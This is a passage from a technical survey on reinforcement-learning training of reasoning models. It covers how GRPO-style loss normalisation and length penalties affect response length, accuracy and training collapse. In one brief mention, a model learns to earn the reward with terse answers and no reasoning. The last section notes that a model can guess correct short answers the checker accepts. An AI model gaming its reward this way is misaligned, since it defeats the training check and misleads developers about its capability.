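Dividing the loss by response length makes the model learn less from its long responses. If longer responses fail more often than average, this weakens the pressure against them, and responses end up longer than under an unbiased update. If longer responses succeed more often, it weakens the pressure in their favour, and responses end up shorter. Yu and colleagues argue in *DAPO* that averaging over each response slows learning from good long solutions and penalises gibberish and repetition in bad ones too little.

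This calculation pools all responses to a question, but the probability of each token also depends on the text before it. Suppose a response has gone wrong after 1,900 tokens and has no chance of recovering. Each token gets a weight of −1/2,000 if the response ends at 2,000 tokens, but only −1/8,000 if it runs to the 8,000-token limit, so GRPO favours continuing. Once a response has the right answer, GRPO favours stopping, because each token gets +1/1,000 if the response ends at 1,000 tokens, but only +1/3,000 if the model keeps checking until 3,000. The bias should therefore widen the gap in length between wrong and correct responses, but its effect on the overall average is uncertain.

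### Do wrong responses become longer?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from the MATH dataset with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong responses were substantially shorter than those of the GRPO model, as the argument predicts. They plot the reduction but don't state its size. The two methods differ in both the length divisor and the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the length divisor alone. GRPO also gave longer responses in a second comparison, on a Llama model with extra training on mathematical text.

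Nohara and colleagues compared GRPO's divisor with DAPO's and kept the standard deviation in both. They define length bias by its outcome, as the average length of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, divided by the average length of all responses. In the running group this is

$$\frac{2{,}000 - 5{,}000}{3{,}500} \approx -0.86.$$

In the June 2026 version of their paper, they report a large negative value for GRPO's divisor on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which this version uses only in preliminary experiments. They found the same with DRPO, a length-control method that also averages over each response. Both methods trained unstably on this model but not on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from another model's long responses.

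Nohara and colleagues attribute this difference to how much lengths vary among responses to the same question. Early in training, the standard deviation of the lengths was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45 times the mean for the distilled one. In the running group, it is 0.77 times the mean. GRPO weights each token by the inverse of its response's length, so more variation in length makes the weights more unequal. This suggests that the divisor matters more when training starts from a base model than when it starts from a distilled model, as in most studies of length penalties.

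A failed replication of Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) in the same paper is consistent with this. GFPO, a method from 2025, samples a larger group of responses and trains on only some of them, for example the shortest. Nohara and colleagues kept the shortest 8 of 16 responses, but responses grew longer during training and were longer than with DAPO alone. They suspect that discarding long responses also discards the training signal against long failures. The filter gives those failures no weight, while GRPO's divisor only reduces their weight.

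Yu and colleagues reached a similar view of the token-level loss. In their plots, response length grows less with it than without it. They valued it more for stability than for accuracy, and their reports differ on how much it improved accuracy.

### Why the same divisor shortens responses in GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a 2025 variant of GRPO designed to stabilise the training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. It replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

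$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

The ratio $s_i$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Differentiating it brings down the exponent $1/|y_i|$ as a factor, so each token has a weight of about $\hat{A}_i/|y_i|$, as in GRPO, even though GSPO's objective does not explicitly divide the loss by length.

According to Liu, Yin and colleagues, the important difference between GRPO and GSPO is in the clipping. GRPO clips individual tokens, so a response usually keeps some influence on the update. GSPO clips either all of a response's tokens or none. A correct response drops out of the update when $s_i$ rises above an upper bound, and a wrong one when $s_i$ falls below a lower bound. Clip-higher sets the upper bound further from 1 than the lower bound (Liu, Yin and colleagues use 1.0025 and 0.998), so wrong responses tend to reach their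 bound sooner and correct ones dominate the update.

If GSPO clips both unsuccessful responses in the running group, the only remaining weights are +1/1,000 and +1/3,000. Nothing then offsets the preference for short correct responses, so the model's responses get shorter.

Liu, Yin and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reasons about images. Only the loss differed between runs. GRPO lengthened the model's responses, while GSPO steadily shortened them. Their remedy, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's term by $|y_i|$, which cancels the divisor. They report the following results for two text models.

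| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO (%) | AIME 2024, LUSPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

Removing the length divisor made wrong responses shorter in GRPO but made responses overall longer in GSPO. These results are compatible because the divisor's effect depends on which long responses influence the update. In GRPO, the divisor gives long wrong responses too little weight, so removing it discourages them more. In GSPO, many wrong responses drop out of the update and the divisor gives long correct responses too little weight, so removing it reinforces long correct responses more.

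But the training questions can affect response length more than the divisor does. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the image model with GSPO on ViRL39K, a set of science and chart questions, its responses got shorter, but they got longer when DAPO's mathematics questions were added, even though the divisor was the same. They attribute the increase to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics questions require. Their reward also deducted up to 0.3 from responses close to the length limit. Every run had this deduction, so it can't by itself explain the difference between GSPO and LUSPO, but it does mean that the averaging of the loss wasn't the only influence on length.

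### How much of the lengthening comes from the bias?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that responses grow longer mainly because the loss spreads the advantage evenly over tokens, whereas others have credited the growth to better reasoning. According to the paper, training on wrong responses lengthens the output because each additional token makes the penalty on each token smaller.

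Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on CountDown puzzles with GRPO and with two simpler methods. One raised the probability of the model's own correct responses and ignored the wrong ones. The other also lowered the probability of the wrong ones. Under GRPO and the method that used both kinds of response, wrong responses first became shorter and then much longer. Under the method that used only correct responses, the length of wrong responses stayed roughly constant.

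This is good evidence that wrong responses contribute to the lengthening, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the divisor, because the method without lengthening ignores wrong responses. Dr. GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage, so doing that doesn't by itself create the length bias. Correct responses also lengthened slightly under GRPO, although the divisor favours short ones, so something else must also have affected length.

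Leaving out the wrong responses isn't a free remedy either. On CountDown, accuracy was 53.6% with correct responses only, 65.9% with both kinds and 71.4% with GRPO. (For a smaller model with 0.5 billion parameters, the correct-only method did best.)

The difficulty of the training questions also affects length. In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) sorted geometry questions by how often a model answered them correctly in eight attempts. Training only on the hardest questions, with at most two correct attempts, made responses much longer and improved accuracy only marginally. Training only on the easiest, with at least six correct attempts, gave shorter responses and better accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the divisor, because hard questions produce more wrong responses and the divisor favours long ones.

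Counting wrong responses isn't enough to establish this, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If one response out of eight is correct, it has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones has −0.38, so the correct and wrong responses have equal total weight. Hard questions could still lengthen responses through the divisor if the model can detect partway through that an attempt is failing. They could also lengthen responses regardless of the divisor, because longer attempts at them succeed more often. Xiao and colleagues would have had to train on the hard questions with a different divisor to distinguish these explanations.

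GRPO also doesn't reliably lengthen responses. Xiao and colleagues found that their vision model became more accurate under GRPO without producing longer reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses under plain GRPO shrank almost to nothing, as the model learned to earn the reward with terse answers and no reasoning. In one of Nohara and colleagues' preliminary comparisons, responses became shorter with many updates per batch of samples and longer with only one. The divisor can contribute to growth, but these cases suggest that it doesn't alone determine whether responses get longer or shorter.

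### The related argument about PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that PPO also favours shorter responses when the reward is positive and longer ones when it is negative. The argument applies when the trainer averages the loss over the response and sets the parameter $\lambda$ below 1, which gives tokens further from the end less of the credit or blame for the final reward.

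The simplest case is a value network that always predicts zero, with a reward $r$ at the end of a response of $T$ tokens. The last token then has an advantage of $r$, the one before it $\lambda r$, and so on. (This assumes no other discounting.) The average is

$$\frac{r}{T}\left(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}\right) = \frac{r}{T}\cdot\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the sum in brackets is at most 20, so the average is about $0.02r$ for a 1,000-token response and $0.0025r$ for an 8,000-token one. A long failed response therefore adds less to the loss than a short one.

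*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* tests this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a length limit of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell as responses grew, which the paper calls direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. That conclusion is too strong, because dividing by a larger $T$ reduces the average whatever made the responses longer. Training can change $T$ only indirectly, through the probabilities of tokens. A better argument is that the end marker of a failed response gets a weight of $r/T$, so the update discourages stopping early more than stopping late, as in GRPO.

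PPO may be more exposed to this effect than GRPO, because its advantages don't have to sum to zero. If nearly every attempt at a set of hard questions fails and the value network hasn't yet learned to expect failure, most advantages are negative and few positive ones offset them. An accurate value network would remove much of this imbalance.

The PPO objective doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined did. Three are in the widely used libraries trl, OpenRLHF and verl. The other two belong to SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which reproduced DeepSeek's growth in response length, so some of that growth may come from the way their code divides by length. The researchers suspect that the practice came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block only divides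 by a constant.

### Does an unbiased loss train better?

He and colleagues argue that dividing by length helps by reducing noise in the gradient. Without the divisor, a response's gradient is a sum with one term per token. If these terms vary about equally and independently, the variance of the sum is proportional to the length. He and colleagues tested this on 128 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to one mathematics question and found that the squared deviations from the average gradient grew roughly in proportion to length.

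They then compare the noise in each method's gradient with the size of its expected value. Apart from factors common to all the methods, this ratio is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/|y_i|}} \ \text{ for GRPO}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i |y_i|}}{G} \ \text{ for DAPO and Dr. GRPO}.$$

For the running group, these values are about 22.6 and 29.6, so giving every token the same weight produces 31% more noise relative to the signal. This happens because equal token weights make the update depend mostly on $y_4$, a single long sample. The methods are equal only if all responses have the same length.

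VL Norm, He and colleagues' own method, chooses the weights that minimise this noise. It multiplies the unaveraged gradient of each response by

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{|y_i|^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j |y_j|^{-\alpha}},$$

where $M$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ every token has the same weight, as in Dr. GRPO, and at $\alpha = 1$ the noise is lowest.

He and colleagues call VL Norm unbiased because its weights always add up to $1/M$. That reasoning requires a response's expected gradient to be the same whatever its length, which can't hold if long responses are wrong more often. At $\alpha = 1$ the weights within a group are proportional to GRPO's, so a token of $y_1$ still counts three times as much as one of $y_2$, and a token of $y_4$ a quarter as much as one of $y_3$. VL Norm removes a different bias, which is that GRPO's and DAPO's updates shrink as responses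 lengthen during training. This shrinking may matter less than it seems, because AdamW, an optimiser that Yu and colleagues and many others use, largely compensates for slow changes in gradient size.

The same paper has the most direct accuracy comparison of the divisors. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on CountDown and on mathematics, with a length limit of 3,072 tokens. All four methods below divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so they differ only in how they average the loss.

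| Method | CountDown, 3B | CountDown, 7B | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO's divisor | 0.811 | 0.827 | 0.509 | 0.573 | 0.680 |
| DAPO's divisor | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.505 | 0.578 | 0.672 |
| Dr. GRPO's constant | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.502 | 0.576 | 0.662 |
| VL Norm, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.847 | 0.821 | 0.506 | 0.590 | 0.691 |

Removing the length bias didn't raise average accuracy here, and the full version of Dr. GRPO, without the standard deviation, also averaged 0.662. VL Norm's small lead over GRPO can't come from removing the bias, because within a group it gives more weight to the same responses as GRPO does. The lead may come from differences in scale between groups and over time, or from chance. He and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its test score, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

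GRPO's lead over the constant comes almost entirely from CountDown, where it is 3.0 points with the smaller model and 3.7 with the larger. He and colleagues report that responses to these puzzles often exceeded the length limit and dominated the gradient, and that training with DAPO's divisor or a constant tended to produce sudden jumps in randomness followed by drops in accuracy. The constant still scored lower with a higher limit of 8,192 tokens, reaching 0.819 with the smaller model, compared with 0.874 for GRPO's divisor.

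On mathematics, GRPO's divisor scores 0.7 points higher than the constant divisor for the smaller model and 0.3 points lower for the larger. He et al. also got better mathematics results from VL Norm with $\alpha = 0.75$, which gives long responses more weight than $\alpha = 1$ does. They think this is because long responses are more informative in mathematics. The right weight for long responses therefore seems to depend on whether they usually contain long derivations or unfinished attempts.

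## Why do length penalties sometimes make training collapse?

A length penalty sometimes works for a few dozen training steps before training collapses. Responses keep shrinking until they are too short for the model to solve problems, and accuracy drops steeply. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) saw this when they trained Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, with Arora and Zanette's penalty at a strength of 0.2. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps.

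This penalty applies only to correct answers, and a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, however short the wrong one is. Part of the cause of the collapse is probably how GRPO converts rewards into advantages.

### When every answer is correct

Suppose all three responses to a question are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the trainer deducts $c$ for each token. Let $m$ be the mean length and $s$ the standard deviation of the lengths. The mean reward is then $1 - cm$, the standard deviation of the rewards is $cs$, and

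$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(1 - c\,|y_i|) - (1 - c\,m)}{c\,s} = -\frac{|y_i| - m}{s}.$$

The price per token cancels. Here $m$ is 2,000 and $s$ is about 816, which gives the following advantages.

| Length | Without division, $c = 10^{-4}$ | Without division, $c = 10^{-7}$ | With division, either price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.1 | +0.0001 | +1.22 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | −0.1 | −0.0001 | −1.22 |

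(Software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor so that it never divides by zero. A constant of $10^{-8}$ changes nothing here, but one of $10^{-4}$ would reduce the advantages at the lower price to ±0.55.)

In a group with both right and wrong answers, the size of the penalty coefficient still affects the advantages. If the trainer penalizes only the correct responses in the running example, a coefficient of $10^{-4}$ puts the advantage of $y_1$ about 0.49 above that of $y_2$, and a coefficient of $10^{-7}$ puts it only 0.0004 above. Lowering the coefficient therefore weakens the penalty on questions that the model sometimes fails, but not on questions that it always solves. Groups with only correct answers are common. If each attempt succeeds 95% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group succeed 44% of the time.

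Arora and Zanette left out the division for this reason. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) similarly show in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that when every answer in a group is correct, the longer-than-average ones get a negative advantage, however small the penalty is.

Their experiments seem to show this cancellation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with Arora and Zanette's penalty at strengths of 0.01 and 0.2, apparently with GRPO's usual division. After 800 steps, responses on MATH500 averaged 1,349 tokens at the lower strength and 1,265 at the higher, so a twentyfold difference in strength hardly changed the length. Accuracy was 76.0% at the lower strength and 60.5% at the higher, compared with 87.2% for GRPO without a penalty.

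Once shortening makes some answers wrong, the group again contains both correct and incorrect answers, and correctness dominates the advantages, which counteracts further shortening. But this happens only on the training questions, and only while some attempts still succeed. The model can also learn to write less on harder questions, and if every attempt at one of those fails, a correct-only reward gives no signal to restore the longer reasoning.

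### What the length divisor adds

GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. In the all-correct group, each token of the shortest response therefore has a weight of +1.22/1,000 and each token of the longest has −1.22/3,000. The push towards the short response is three times as strong per token as the push away from the long one.

This asymmetry shifts training towards shorter responses. The length term makes a response more likely if its score is above the mean score, and less likely if it is below. With the divisor, the three scores are +0.00122, 0 and −0.00041, and their mean is +0.00027. If these lengths represent the model's typical output, the 2,000-token response becomes less likely even though its length is average, because its score of 0 is below the mean. Without the divisor, its score would equal the mean, and the length term would not change its likelihood.

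With DAPO's divisor or a constant, the per-token updates are equal in size and opposite in direction. The same penalty can therefore act differently in two implementations that are both called GRPO. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write GRPO with the per-response divisor, while Li, Lou and colleagues write it without. Neither team works out how the divisor changes the penalty.

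### When every answer is wrong

A fixed penalty per token also teaches the model to give up early on questions it always fails, and the size of the penalty again cancels out. If all three responses are wrong, their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same as when all three are correct. With GRPO's divisor, each token of the shortest wrong answer gets +0.00122, more than the +0.001 that each token of $y_1$, a correct answer of the same length, gets in the running example.

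Lee and colleagues prove the cancellation for two wrong responses and estimate how often it matters. If each of 16 attempts has a 20% chance of success, all of them fail in about 2.8% of groups. Lee and colleagues suggest that accuracy may drop as low as 20% on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, although their starting model solves 78.4% of those. But that average can include many questions on which the model nearly always fails. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all 16 fail in 85% of groups.

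### Discarding both kinds of group

Dynamic sampling was not designed as a repair for length penalties, but by replacing questions whose answers are all correct or all wrong, it removes the groups in which the strength of the penalty cancels. (This holds if the filter checks correctness. One that checks total reward would keep these groups, because the length term makes their rewards differ.)

Dynamic sampling also removes much of the penalty's effect, because it filters out groups with uniform outcomes. At a penalty coefficient of $10^{-7}$, nearly all of the pressure on length comes from these groups, so filtering them out may stop the penalty from working. Mu and colleagues introduced their length term partly to get a training signal from such groups, and filtering would remove that signal.

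With a stronger penalty, the mixed groups can be enough to shorten responses. Li, Lou and colleagues filtered out groups in which every response earned the maximum reward. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,764 tokens on MATH500, compared with 5,006 for the same model trained without a length term. Presumably the brevity it learned on questions it sometimes failed carried over to the easy ones.

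### Do penalties on wrong answers cause collapse?

In the most direct test, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 responses per question. Correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and wrong answers had a separate length term with a weight between 0 and 0.10. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, where the starting model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens per response.

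| Step | Weight 0, first run | Weight 0, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| 800 | 87.0 | 67.8 | 65.4 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| Tokens at step 1,200 | 2,255 | 591 | 901 | 991 | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. Lee and colleagues conclude that such terms are a primary cause of collapse. But one of the two runs that applied the term only to correct answers also collapsed. If runs collapsed half the time regardless of setting, all three would still collapse by chance one time in eight.

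The printed formulas are a bigger problem for this explanation. With $\beta$ for the weight and $L$ for the length limit, the term for a wrong answer is

$$-\beta\left(1 - \frac{|y_i|}{L}\right).$$

At a weight of 0.10 and their limit of 8,192 tokens, a wrong answer loses 0.088 in reward if it is 1,000 tokens long and 0.002 if it is 8,000 tokens long. This favours long wrong answers, whereas the collapse is supposed to come from pressure towards short ones.

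Two published methods in the comparison, GRPO-LEAD and ReCut, also collapsed, and their listed formulas don't penalise long wrong answers more than short ones either. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1, and ReCut deducts less from a wrong answer the longer it is. Only one of the listed rewards penalises long wrong answers more, through a uniform deduction of up to 0.3. The run with that reward ended at 68.0% on MATH-500 and solved none of the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Unless the code differs from the formulas, extra penalties on long wrong answers can't explain most of these collapses. All of the collapsed methods reward short correct answers, which makes that reward the obvious candidate.

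Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse of the second correct-only run to pressure to shorten correct answers. They say correct responses became so similar in length that tiny differences produced advantages that grew without limit. This can't be literally right, because their own calculation gives two responses advantages of ±1 whatever the difference in length, and no standardised advantage in a group of 16 can exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. However, the advantages don't shrink as the lengths converge. Lengths of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens produce the same ±1 as lengths of 1,000 and 3,000, so the pressure to shorten continues after the useful savings are gone.

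Even in the correct-only run that Lee and colleagues call stable, accuracy on harder problems fell from 55.3% to 33.2% on OlympiadBench and from 30.0% to 10.0% on AIME 2025. Evaluating only on MATH-500 would have missed most of this drop.

### Penalising length in fewer groups

Dai and colleagues think that length penalties fail because they apply before the model can reliably solve the problem. Their remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in each batch by solve rate and applies Arora and Zanette's penalty only to the top 20%. The other groups get the ordinary reward of 1 or 0. In a batch of 128 questions, the penalty applies to about 25.

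They trained on questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly in two to six of eight attempts, and compared the result with the collapsing run.

| Model | Average accuracy, five benchmarks (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.90 | 95.4 | 2,370 | 74.1 | 15,326 |
| Penalty on all groups, before collapse | 81.94 | 95.4 | 1,323 | 71.9 | 9,266 |
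| Penalty on all groups, after collapse | 68.48 | 94.6 | 250 | 32.1 | 2,037 |
| GRPO-λ | 83.42 | 95.5 | 1,114 | 74.4 | 8,714 |

After the collapse, the model still solved grade-school problems using about a tenth of the original number of tokens, but it lost more than half of its accuracy on the AIME. This fits the idea that brevity learned on easier questions carries over to harder ones.

GRPO-λ remained stable for 100 steps. This may be partly because it shortened responses more slowly, but slower shortening doesn't explain the whole difference. On AMC problems, GRPO-λ reached about 94% accuracy with roughly 5,000 tokens, while the run with a penalty on every group needed about 7,000.

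GRPO-λ penalises length only in the fifth of groups with the highest solve rates and rewards the rest of the batch for correctness alone. The penalised groups are also the most likely to be all correct. Because the method still divides by the standard deviation, the penalty strength of 0.2 has no effect on the advantages in all-correct groups. GRPO-λ also selects groups by rank rather than by a fixed threshold, so it keeps penalising the top fifth even when the model is getting worse at all of them. A run of 100 steps is too short to show whether this matters.

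### Comparing correct answers only with each other

Peng and colleagues name two causes of lost accuracy. The first is a diluted length baseline. Suppose that the trainer charges only correct responses, that a share $p$ of the group is correct, and that $m$ is the mean length of the correct responses. Before any division, the advantage of a correct response is

$$(1 - p) - c\,\big(|y_i| - p\,m\big).$$

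The length term therefore compares the response's length with $pm$, which is less than $m$, the average length of the correct responses, whenever the group contains a wrong one. In the running example, $m$ is 2,000 and $pm$ is 1,000, so $y_1$ gets no credit for being short even though it is half as long as the average correct response.

Peng and colleagues say that this over-penalises correct answers, but the dilution lowers every correct response's advantage by the same amount, here 0.1 with a penalty coefficient of $10^{-4}$. It therefore can't distort the comparison among them, and the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ remains 0.2. It does weaken the contrast between correct and unsuccessful responses, whose average advantages shrink from +0.5 and −0.5 to +0.4 and −0.4. GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores most of that contrast and brings the two averages to about ±0.98.

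The second cause is a penalty that doesn't match the difficulty of the problem, which is also why Xiang and colleagues weighted their penalty by solve rate.

Their fix, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), computes separate advantages for correctness and length. To get the length advantage, DDCA applies the sigmoid from Arora and Zanette's penalty to each correct response, subtracts the average for the other correct responses, and multiplies the result by the solve rate. Wrong responses get no length advantage. DDCA doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the penalty keeps its strength in all-correct groups. At a strength of 0.2, the three correct responses of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would get length advantages of about +0.08, 0 and −0.08.

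Peng and colleagues trained two small models on 2,470 competition problems and compared DDCA with GRPO plus a fixed price per token.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy (%) | GSM8K tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 81.2 | 1,683 | 21.9 | 12,158 |
| with fixed price | 76.1 | 421 | 23.3 | 10,160 |
| with DDCA | 85.0 | 1,211 | 26.5 | 9,616 |
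| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 86.9 | 1,700 | 31.1 | 8,301 |
| with fixed price | 77.2 | 224 | 27.5 | 6,437 |
| with DDCA | 86.9 | 672 | 29.8 | 6,109 |

The fixed length penalty hurt accuracy most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, with drops of 5.1 and 9.7 points. Neither of the two named causes explains this, since both should do the most harm on hard questions. Over-compression explains it better. The training set contained no grade-school problems, so failures on them could not have slowed the shortening.

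DDCA also differs from the run with a fixed length penalty in several ways, including that it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An ablation tested some of these differences separately. Without the solve-rate weighting, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 21.9% instead of 26.5%. When the length part compared each response with the whole group, accuracy was 25.4%, and responses on MATH500 averaged 3,973 tokens instead of 3,248. No variant restored the division, so removing it may account for much of the improvement over GRPO.

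DDCA still measures length in standard deviations, a weakness it shares with Arora and Zanette's penalty. As a result, the pressure to shorten responses, though weaker than under GRPO, doesn't fade as the responses become more alike in length.

### A penalty that fades as lengths converge

Li, Lou and colleagues think this scaling is why Arora and Zanette's penalty reduced accuracy on MATH500. On easy questions, a confident model writes responses of almost equal length, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation and remove a large part of the reward. In one of their examples, the trained model answered a question about rotating a complex number with a single garbled line and got it wrong.

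Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), measures length against the group's mean length. It multiplies the correctness reward by a factor:

$$R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,|y_i|/\bar{\ell}},$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the mean length of all responses in the group, right or wrong, and $\alpha$ is 0.33 in the mathematics runs. In the running example $\bar{\ell}$ is 3,500, so $y_1$ earns 0.91 and $y_2$ earns 0.78. Two correct responses of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens would differ by only about 0.002, compared with 0.09 under Arora and Zanette's penalty at a strength of 0.2.

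Li, Lou and colleagues present multiplying the reward by a length factor as the main advance over adding a length term. An added term can reward the model for being short even when the answer is wrong, whereas multiplying a wrong answer's reward of zero by a length factor still gives zero. They report that every added penalty they tried degraded performance, and that training with Kimi k1.5's rule collapsed, though they give no figures for that run. However, they show that when rewards are 1 or 0, multiplying is equivalent to an existing method, penalizing length only in correct answers. Multiplication is more useful for tasks with graded rewards, where no clear line separates correct from incorrect.

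For checkable answers, the calibration matters more. If a group contained only these two responses, GRPO would still turn the 0.002 difference into advantages of ±1, so the method must filter out all-correct groups. For the remaining groups, Li, Lou and colleagues choose the largest $\alpha$ at which a correct answer of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. Longer correct answers can still get a negative one. For example, if 15 of 16 responses are correct and close to average length, a correct response about 27% longer than average gets a negative advantage.

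The GR³ runs lasted 1,000 steps, ten times as long as those of Dai and colleagues. At 7 billion parameters, GR³ scored 60.1% on the 2024 AIME with 7,923 tokens, compared with 57.1% and 11,079 tokens for GRPO without a length term. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GR³ scored 41.6% and GRPO 42.4%, but GR³ used about a third fewer tokens. These results are the best evidence so far that training with a length penalty can stay stable over a long run.

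The group mean also has a drawback, because failed responses affect it. If $y_4$ had stopped at 2,000 tokens instead of running to 8,000, the mean would be 2,000 and $y_2$ would earn 0.67 instead of 0.78. A correct answer therefore gets a smaller penalty when a failed response in its group is longer.

### Adjusting the strength during training

Other repairs change the strength of the penalty as training proceeds. Lee and colleagues do this in their Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward (ACOER), in which a correct response earns

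$$1 + \alpha_t\,\frac{\log\big(1 + 5\,(1 - |y_i|/B_t)\big)}{\log 6}.$$

The budget $B_t$ is 85% of the recent average length of correct responses, with a minimum of 512 tokens. The strength $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.02. It rises by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% if accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps. (The printed logarithm has no value for responses more than 2% longer than the recent average, so the code must limit it somehow.)

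After 1,200 steps, the model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens (2,134). Accuracy on OlympiadBench stayed at 55.3% with 46% fewer tokens, so ACOER avoided the accuracy losses of the fixed correct-only bonus. However, accuracy on the hardest MATH-500 problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from a single run, and one of the two runs with the fixed bonus also kept most of its accuracy on MATH-500.

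Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, treat the strength as part of a constrained optimisation problem. The trainer sets a target length $L_t$, and training maximises the correctness reward subject to the average length staying at or below it. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price for breaking the constraint that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\text{average length}}{L_t} - 1\right),\ 0,\ 1\right).$$

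If responses are too long on average, $\lambda$ rises. If they are short enough, it falls, at a speed set by $\eta$. A response scores +1 or −1 for correctness, minus

$$\lambda\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{|y_i|}{L_t} - 1\right),$$

and the total can't go below −1. Wrong answers are already at −1, so in effect only correct ones pay for length. Responses below the target pay nothing, so a group of short correct answers gives no signal to shorten further.

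With a tuned $\lambda$ and a target of 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on four competition benchmarks fell from 15,727 tokens to 5,873, and its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.9%. With a constant $\lambda$ of 0.1, the average response was 6,635 tokens and accuracy was 31.5%. Tuning $\lambda$ helped less with a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. At a target of 8,000 tokens, both versions shortened responses by about 38%, and accuracy fell by 5.5 points with the tuned $\lambda$ and 5.7 with the constant one. At 12,000 tokens, the tuned $\lambda$ did better on the mathematics benchmarks, but the constant one did slightly better on general science and knowledge questions.

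Li, Ma and colleagues report no collapse with a constant penalty multiplier $\lambda$, so their experiments show how well tuning it works in runs that were already fairly stable. They also switched off dynamic sampling and still divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group consists of three correct responses of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens and the target is 4,000, only the longest is penalized. The advantages are then +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for practically any $\lambda$ above zero, so lowering $\lambda$ can't gradually weaken the penalty's effect in such groups. This may be why average length in training settled near 2,000 tokens, half the target, although correctness training alone could also have shortened the responses.

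ACOER has the same limitation, because Lee and colleagues trained it with standard GRPO and never let $\alpha_t$ fall below 0.01. In an all-correct group, its control loop can't reduce the pressure to shorten responses at all. Moonshot AI periodically switched the length penalty off when training its 2026 model Kimi K2.5, which removed that pressure from every group for a time.

### Rewarding short answers only if they are reliable

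All of these repairs rely on the checker's verdict on each response. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this verdict is unreliable for short answers, because a model can guess the right answer even when its reasoning doesn't support it.

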